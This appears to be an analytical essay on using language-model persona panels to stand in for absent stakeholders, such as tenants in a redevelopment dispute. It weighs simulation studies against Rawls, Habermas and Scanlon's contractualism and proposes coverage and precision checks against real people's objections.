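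The published rates from the card task fit either possibility. Human groups failed to agree 48.9% of the time, and the reasoning groups 4.4% of the time. The simulated disagreements could all have occurred where the people also disagreed, or all where the people agreed. To find out, someone would have to count how often both groups agree, only the people do, only the agents do, or neither does. Shao has published the score of every replay, so the count is possible, but three replays of each of the 45 groups produced only about 6 disagreements in reasoning mode and 20 in chat mode. Collecting 50 would take about 1,100 replays in reasoning mode or 340 in chat mode, and ideally many more human groups to match them.

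The closest existing evidence, from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is mildly encouraging. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. When at least one disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so disagreement was a sign of a harder question. But it was a poor predictor of where people disagreed, since its correlation with disagreement among 100 human annotators was only 0.30. These judges ran on different models and had no roles, so a single-model panel of personas could do better or worse.

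The Korean surveys provide one small test with personas. Environmental penalties were the only question that clearly divided GPT-6-sol's personas, and real respondents were also divided on it, 54 to 46. Real respondents were even more closely divided over climate technology and home loans, but 88% and 98% of the personas, respectively, took the same side. Agreement among personas therefore doesn't rule out a real division. Disagreement among them may indicate one, but the evidence for this is a single question, on which the personas reversed the positions of younger and older respondents.

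Disagreement that remains after the talks can also have causes unrelated to the real parties, such as an instruction never to compromise, a caricatured persona, or a model whose answers change at random. A planner could repeat the talks and reword the prompt to see whether the same persona raises the same objection. If the tenants' persona refuses in half the runs for a different reason each time, there is little to follow up. If it asks about the rent in nearly every run, someone should ask the real tenants about the rent.

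### Where simulations have matched people

Simulation can be defended without claiming that personas match people in every respect. A planner with no access to the tenants may be better off with a rough guide than with none, and several simulations have produced results close to those of real people on particular measures.

In Jang and colleagues' Shin-Kori replay, GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna identified the more supportive of two groups in all 21 comparisons where the real groups clearly differed. In the Claude Haiku 5.5 replay, initial support for resuming construction was close enough to the real panel's that the difference could be chance. The correct order may be enough for a planner who needs to know which of two neighbourhoods is likely to object more.

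Some results on the card task also matched. Shao counted how often discussion left a group with fewer correct members than before. This happened in 4.3% of the chat groups and 4.0% of the human groups, and a statistical test confirmed that the rates were within five points of each other. The test isn't very demanding, since a simulation in which no group ever got worse would have differed from the human rate by only four points. Qwen3-14B's groups improved 37.7% of the time, compared with 41.0% for human groups.

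In other simulations, fine-tuning on real discussions brought the results for the contested statements closer to those of people, and verbalized sampling did the same for the donations to charity.

Agents that matched people on one measure often differed from them on another. Qwen's card-task groups improved about as often as people's but got worse in 10.7% of cases. Claude's deals over the jersey were about as lopsided as people's, but its agents never walked away. In the reactor replay, Qwen-3.8-flash's agents came close to the panel after reading the arguments, but only because their support for construction fell sharply while the panel's rose slightly. At the start of the replay, 37% of GPT-4.1-mini's agents said they were undecided, almost the same as the panel's 35.8%, but the share ranged from 11% to 67% among the other models.

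The evidence that personas help with surveys is similarly mixed, and what a persona contains probably matters more than whether one is used. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that, on most questions, describing a persona's values predicted answers better than naming its country. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) tested two small open models on Americans' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. Both models did clearly better than random guessing, but adding demographic details did not consistently improve their answers and sometimes made them worse for groups with few respondents.

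Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use, which is to collect arguments from the simulation without treating the final vote as a forecast. By the end of the GPT-6-sol debates, roughly three-quarters of the agents had given reasons for both sides. A list of such reasons could help a planner prepare for a meeting with the tenants even if the personas' verdict is wrong. Jang and colleagues couldn't check whether real Koreans would give the same reasons, because the surveys recorded opinions but not arguments. In the street dispute, the planner could check this by writing down the personas' arguments before the meeting and comparing them with what the tenants raise.

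## Whether a hypothetical agreement needs the real parties

Comparing the personas' arguments with the tenants' own assumes that the real tenants set the standard. A contractualist can reply that the agreement was always meant to be hypothetical, so a panel of personas can contradict the results of every survey and citizens' meeting without being wrong.

This reply has some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, most modern contract theories rely on hypothetical agreement. They ask what people would accept if asked, and they imagine those people as better informed or more impartial than they are. No prominent theorist thinks an opinion poll could settle whether a rule is justified. But the imagined agreement gives real people a reason to follow a rule only if they share, or could share, the imagined parties' reasons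 for choosing it. A persona panel's agreement may therefore differ from the tenants' current opinions, provided it rests on reasons the tenants share or could share.

### One chooser behind a veil of ignorance

The best case for doing without the real parties comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles free and equal people would choose for the basic institutions of their society. They choose in an imagined "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides each person's class, talents, religion and aims in life. They still know general facts, such as those of economics and psychology. Someone who might turn out to be a tenant or a developer has no reason to choose rules that favor one over the other.

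Rawls's veil of ignorance hides from the parties everything that might make them disagree. Since they are also equally rational, the same arguments convince them all, and one party chosen at random can decide for everyone. Their unanimity is not suspicious, because Rawls designed the situation to produce it. A planner might defend a panel of personas generated by a single model in the same way.

Rawls calls the choice of principles in the original position "a fair agreement or bargain". Hampton (1980), in *Contracts and Choices*, replies that no contractual agreement on his principles takes place there, and that none ought to. People make a contract when they want different things and each gives something up. Behind the veil, nobody knows of any difference to bargain over, so the result looks like one person's choice. That choice may still be a good one, but the argument for it depends on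 how Rawls describes the chooser, and the number of people who agree adds no support.

A single-model panel shares this weakness but lacks Rawls's defence. Rawls states the conditions that make his parties think alike and argues that his readers already accept them as fair. Anyone who disagrees can say which condition is wrong. Nobody has proposed the habits a model picks up in training as fair conditions, and a planner can't easily list them. Unlike the veil, the panel's instructions also specify who each persona is, so that the tenant and the developer will argue from different interests. If the two still reason alike, the panel has failed at its purpose.

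A planner who wanted a Rawlsian argument could ask a model to propose a redevelopment rule as if it did not know whether it would be a tenant, a shopkeeper or a developer under that rule. One answer would be enough, and readers could judge it by its premises. Levine and colleagues list this kind of choice as a separate method from virtual bargaining. Rawls rejected bargaining as a basis for justice because it rewards whoever would lose least by walking away. The planner therefore can't use his argument to defend the bargaining prompt, because that prompt's ideal, the Nash product, measures each party's gain relative to what it would get without a deal.

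Rawls also gives real people a role. On the philosopher Samuel Freeman's reading, the original position justifies his principles of justice only provisionally, and the justification is complete when actual citizens endorse them for their own reasons.

### Objections from Dworkin and Habermas

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract doesn't bind anyone. Even if a better-informed version of a tenant would have agreed to move out, the actual tenant has promised nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives the usual answer, that Rawls meant the original position to help people discover what their own convictions about justice commit them to, rather than to create new obligations.

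That answer defends the theory by limiting how its results can be used. The planner can't report that the tenants have consented, or hold them to terms that a persona accepted. At most, the planner can show them an argument and ask whether they share its premises.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in a discussion, and that people must actually hold this discussion because nobody can conduct it alone. One of his reasons is that others tend to describe a person's interests from their own point of view, and the person's taking part is the best protection against this. People may also come to understand their own interests differently when somebody questions them.

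A six-speaker transcript written by one model is closer to solitary reasoning than to the discussion Habermas has in mind, even though it looks like such a discussion. The Korean debates are an example, since they mostly reached the same positions as the sealed monologues. Using six different models would not answer the objection either, because none of them is an actual tenant.

Defenders of hypothetical agreement can answer that real discussions are far from ideal. A developer who brings a lawyer may out-argue tenants who have the better case, and some of the people affected, such as future residents, can't attend. Habermas also idealises, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because real people have biases and false beliefs. Habermas's objection to hypothetical agreement is strongest where the parties are available and nobody has asked them. The emergency doctor can rely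 on presumed consent because the patient is unconscious and can't be asked, which isn't true of the tenants.

### Errors that idealisation excuses

If the imagined parties may be better informed than the real ones, some differences between personas and people are harmless. Suppose the tenants oppose the plan because of a false rumour that the developer will cut off the heating during construction. A persona that disregards the rumour and accepts the plan makes no mistake if the tenants have no other objection. But suppose one tenant cleans nearby offices at five in the morning and has to live within walking distance. A persona that accepts a flat across town on her behalf misrepresents her interests, and she would refuse the flat even if she were better informed.

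The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical parties so rational and well informed that they have no religious beliefs. They would see no need to protect freedom of religion, so their agreement would be useless to a society of believers and non-believers. The perfectly informed stakeholders in Levine and colleagues' prompt resemble these parties. A family that wants to stay near its church might be represented by a perfectly rational persona that sees no reason to.

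The planner can often tell the two kinds of error apart by correcting the false belief and asking again. If the tenants still refuse after learning that the heating will stay on, they had another reason that the persona didn't reflect. The planner can only run this test with real tenants, so idealisation doesn't justify never consulting them.

The same distinction applies to the earlier experiments. An agent that gives up a wrong answer in the card task may imitate a participant poorly but still be a fair guide to what that participant would conclude after reasoning correctly. This defense doesn't apply to the groups that agreed on the wrong cards.

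In the replay of the Korean reactor poll, all six simulated panels took the opposite side from citizens who had studied and discussed the question. If the personas had differed from the public only by being better informed, their answers should have been closer to those of the informed citizens. Only the personas' own answers could support the claim that they show what perfectly informed Koreans would think.

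### A missing objection and a missing vote

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism suggests a better use for personas. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* sets out three limits on the reasons people may give for rejecting a principle. The reasons must be personal, so a tenant can't object merely that a new building would make the world uglier. They must be individual, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a serious burden on one. They must also be generic, meaning that anyone in a similar position could give them.

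A vote has no special weight on this account. If 39 people on the street want the plan and one would lose her home, the planner has to compare her reason with the strongest reason on the other side, however many people share it. Leaving out ten supporters would change nothing as long as somebody states their reason, but leaving out the woman's objection may make the comparison come out wrong. The other residents can't easily make up for the omission, because they can't raise her loss as an objection of their own.

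Because Scanlon's theory requires reasons to be generic, some of the flatness of personas is also acceptable. A persona need not know a particular tenant's tastes to object that people shouldn't lose their homes at short notice. But a generic reason can be rare. Anyone who uses a wheelchair could object to a fourth-floor flat without a lift, even if only one tenant in the building uses one. Language models tend to leave out rare answers like this, which Scanlon's theory does not justify.

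The argumentation framework turns these ideas into a formal procedure. In its worked example, a household assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. Each of them gives a number for how much the information matters to them under two values:

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

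Only concerns with a strength of at least 2 count, so the partner's concern for privacy is excluded. The smoker can argue against disclosure on privacy grounds because the information is sensitive, belongs to the smoker and would go to someone else. If the smoker had consented, another rule would have cancelled this argument. The partner can argue for disclosure on autonomy grounds because the information would allow better-informed choices. The smoker's concern for autonomy doesn't produce an argument, since only the person who receives the information can argue on those grounds. The smoker's privacy argument has strength 3 and the partner's autonomy argument has strength 2, so the assistant keeps the secret.

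Adding five flatmates who each have an autonomy reason of strength 2 would not change the verdict, because the framework never adds reasons together. One new reason could change it. For example, if the partner has asthma and can object on health grounds with strength 4, the assistant should tell. The framework can include health, but the published example leaves it out for simplicity.

The procedure makes the comparison easy to inspect, but it can't find a value nobody has entered. It also depends heavily on the numbers, which would usually come from the system's designers or from an inference about the situation. If a language model supplies the numbers, they can reintroduce the model's own view, and if the parties supply them, the parties can exaggerate. The link between a high number and a reasonable objection remains informal, and the example wasn't tested on people.

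### Personas in a human discussion

If a missing objection does more damage than a missing vote, a planner can use personas to look for objections and ignore whether the personas finally agree. Jang and colleagues similarly propose collecting arguments from simulated debates. If a persona invents an objection, the group can usually discuss it and drop it in a few minutes. Two studies have tried a related approach by bringing the views of absent people into discussions among those present.

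Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested a tool at a three-day assembly on how a university could reduce its carbon emissions. The 19 delegates were undergraduate volunteers, so most already cared about the subject. No staff or local residents took part, and students at an earlier assembly had struggled to play such people themselves.

In a one-hour session, four small groups first spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed their discussion. GPT-4o then used the transcript to invent three absent stakeholders, at least one of them with little interest in sustainability. Each group read the biographies and chose a persona. The tool then showed what that persona disagreed with and thought was missing from the discussion. It could also suggest a question for the experts.

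The delegates gave the tool an average of 6.16 for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. Several personas were small-business owners who worried about costs, and two groups adopted versions of their questions. One of these questions was how the university's environmental policies might affect nearby small businesses. But the groups rejected most of the suggested questions, and some delegates found them too general or too close to questions they already had. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to "keep the questions relatively general".

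The delegates' average self-reported empathy for people with different views on sustainability also rose, from 5.47 before the assembly to 6.11 after the session. Fulay and Roy don't attribute the increase to the tool, since the delegates had been talking to each other all day and there was no comparison group.

Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of AI intervention in *Consensus or Diversity?*. Sixteen master's students in groups of four discussed two Dutch climate policies by text, one requiring homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient and the other expanding wind power in the North Sea. Each group had one 15-minute session with each kind of AI, which ran on DeepSeek-V4 and posted a message after every two and a half minutes of chat. In one session, the AI introduced a persona whose view was missing and argued from that view, while in the other it summarised the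 common ground and suggested a compromise.

Xia and colleagues based their personas on a national survey of more than 12,000 people. They grouped similar respondents and had a language model write a profile of each group, including its attitudes and main arguments. These personas have a firmer basis than the invented biographies in the student assembly. But grouping can hide an unusual objection, and the model drew its evidence for the counterarguments from a separate collection of documents.

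Like-minded groups often become more extreme when they talk, because members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. With the missing personas, fewer students moved further in their group's initial direction, and most groups' average opinion became more moderate. With the AI that looked for common ground, two of the four groups became more extreme. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. An AI that searches for consensus only among the people present may strengthen the views they already share.

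The students also rated the missing personas higher for bringing in new arguments and balancing the discussion (5.17 against 3.98). The difference was smaller for easing the pressure to conform (4.50 against 3.86), and ratings for respect and empathy did not clearly differ. This is another reason not to give much weight to the rise in empathy among the student delegates.

Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive because they studied only four groups, and the groups' starting opinions differed between the two conditions. They ran no sessions without AI, so the personas may have made the students more moderate, the search for common ground may have made them more extreme, or both. A more moderate group isn't necessarily wiser, and for Scanlon's purposes the new arguments matter more than the shift in opinion.

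### Asking the absent people

Neither study tested the most important question, which is whether the personas raised the objections that the absent people would have raised. Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they didn't ask business owners or university staff about the personas representing them. One student praised the persona of a facilities worker because people in that job know where waste occurs. But the persona's statements were only GPT-4o's guesses about the job, and the university could have asked its own facilities staff.

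A researcher could interview such people first, without showing them anything from the model, and then compare the two lists of objections:

coverage = real objections that the personas also raised / all real objections

precision = personas' objections that real people also raised / all the personas' objections

Suppose the tenants raise 10 objections and their personas raise 20, of which 6 match. Coverage is 60% (6 of the tenants' 10) and precision is 30% (6 of the personas' 20). Low precision matters less than low coverage, because the group can discard objections that nobody holds. How much the four missing objections matter depends on how serious they are, so the researcher should also ask the tenants which objections would make them refuse the plan. If the personas raised six complaints about noise and parking but none about the rent, 60% coverage would be of little use.

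The researcher could then show the tenants the 14 unmatched objections. The tenants might recognise some as good reasons they hadn't thought of, and on Scanlon's view these would count as much as the ones they raised themselves. This step comes second because tenants who see a plausible list first may adopt its points, which would make the personas look more accurate than they were.

A comparison with simpler methods would also help. Fulay and Roy suggest testing their tool against ordinary role-play, and a planner could also ask a model for a list of objections without personas. If the list covered as many of the tenants' objections as the personas did, the biographies would mainly make the points more vivid. That has some value, as several delegates said, but it could also lead people to mistake the model's guesses for statements from real tenants.

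It is also unclear how such tools affect recruitment. One delegate warned that the personas might end up "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". To find out, researchers would have to follow organisers over several assemblies and check whether those with the tool invite fewer outsiders.
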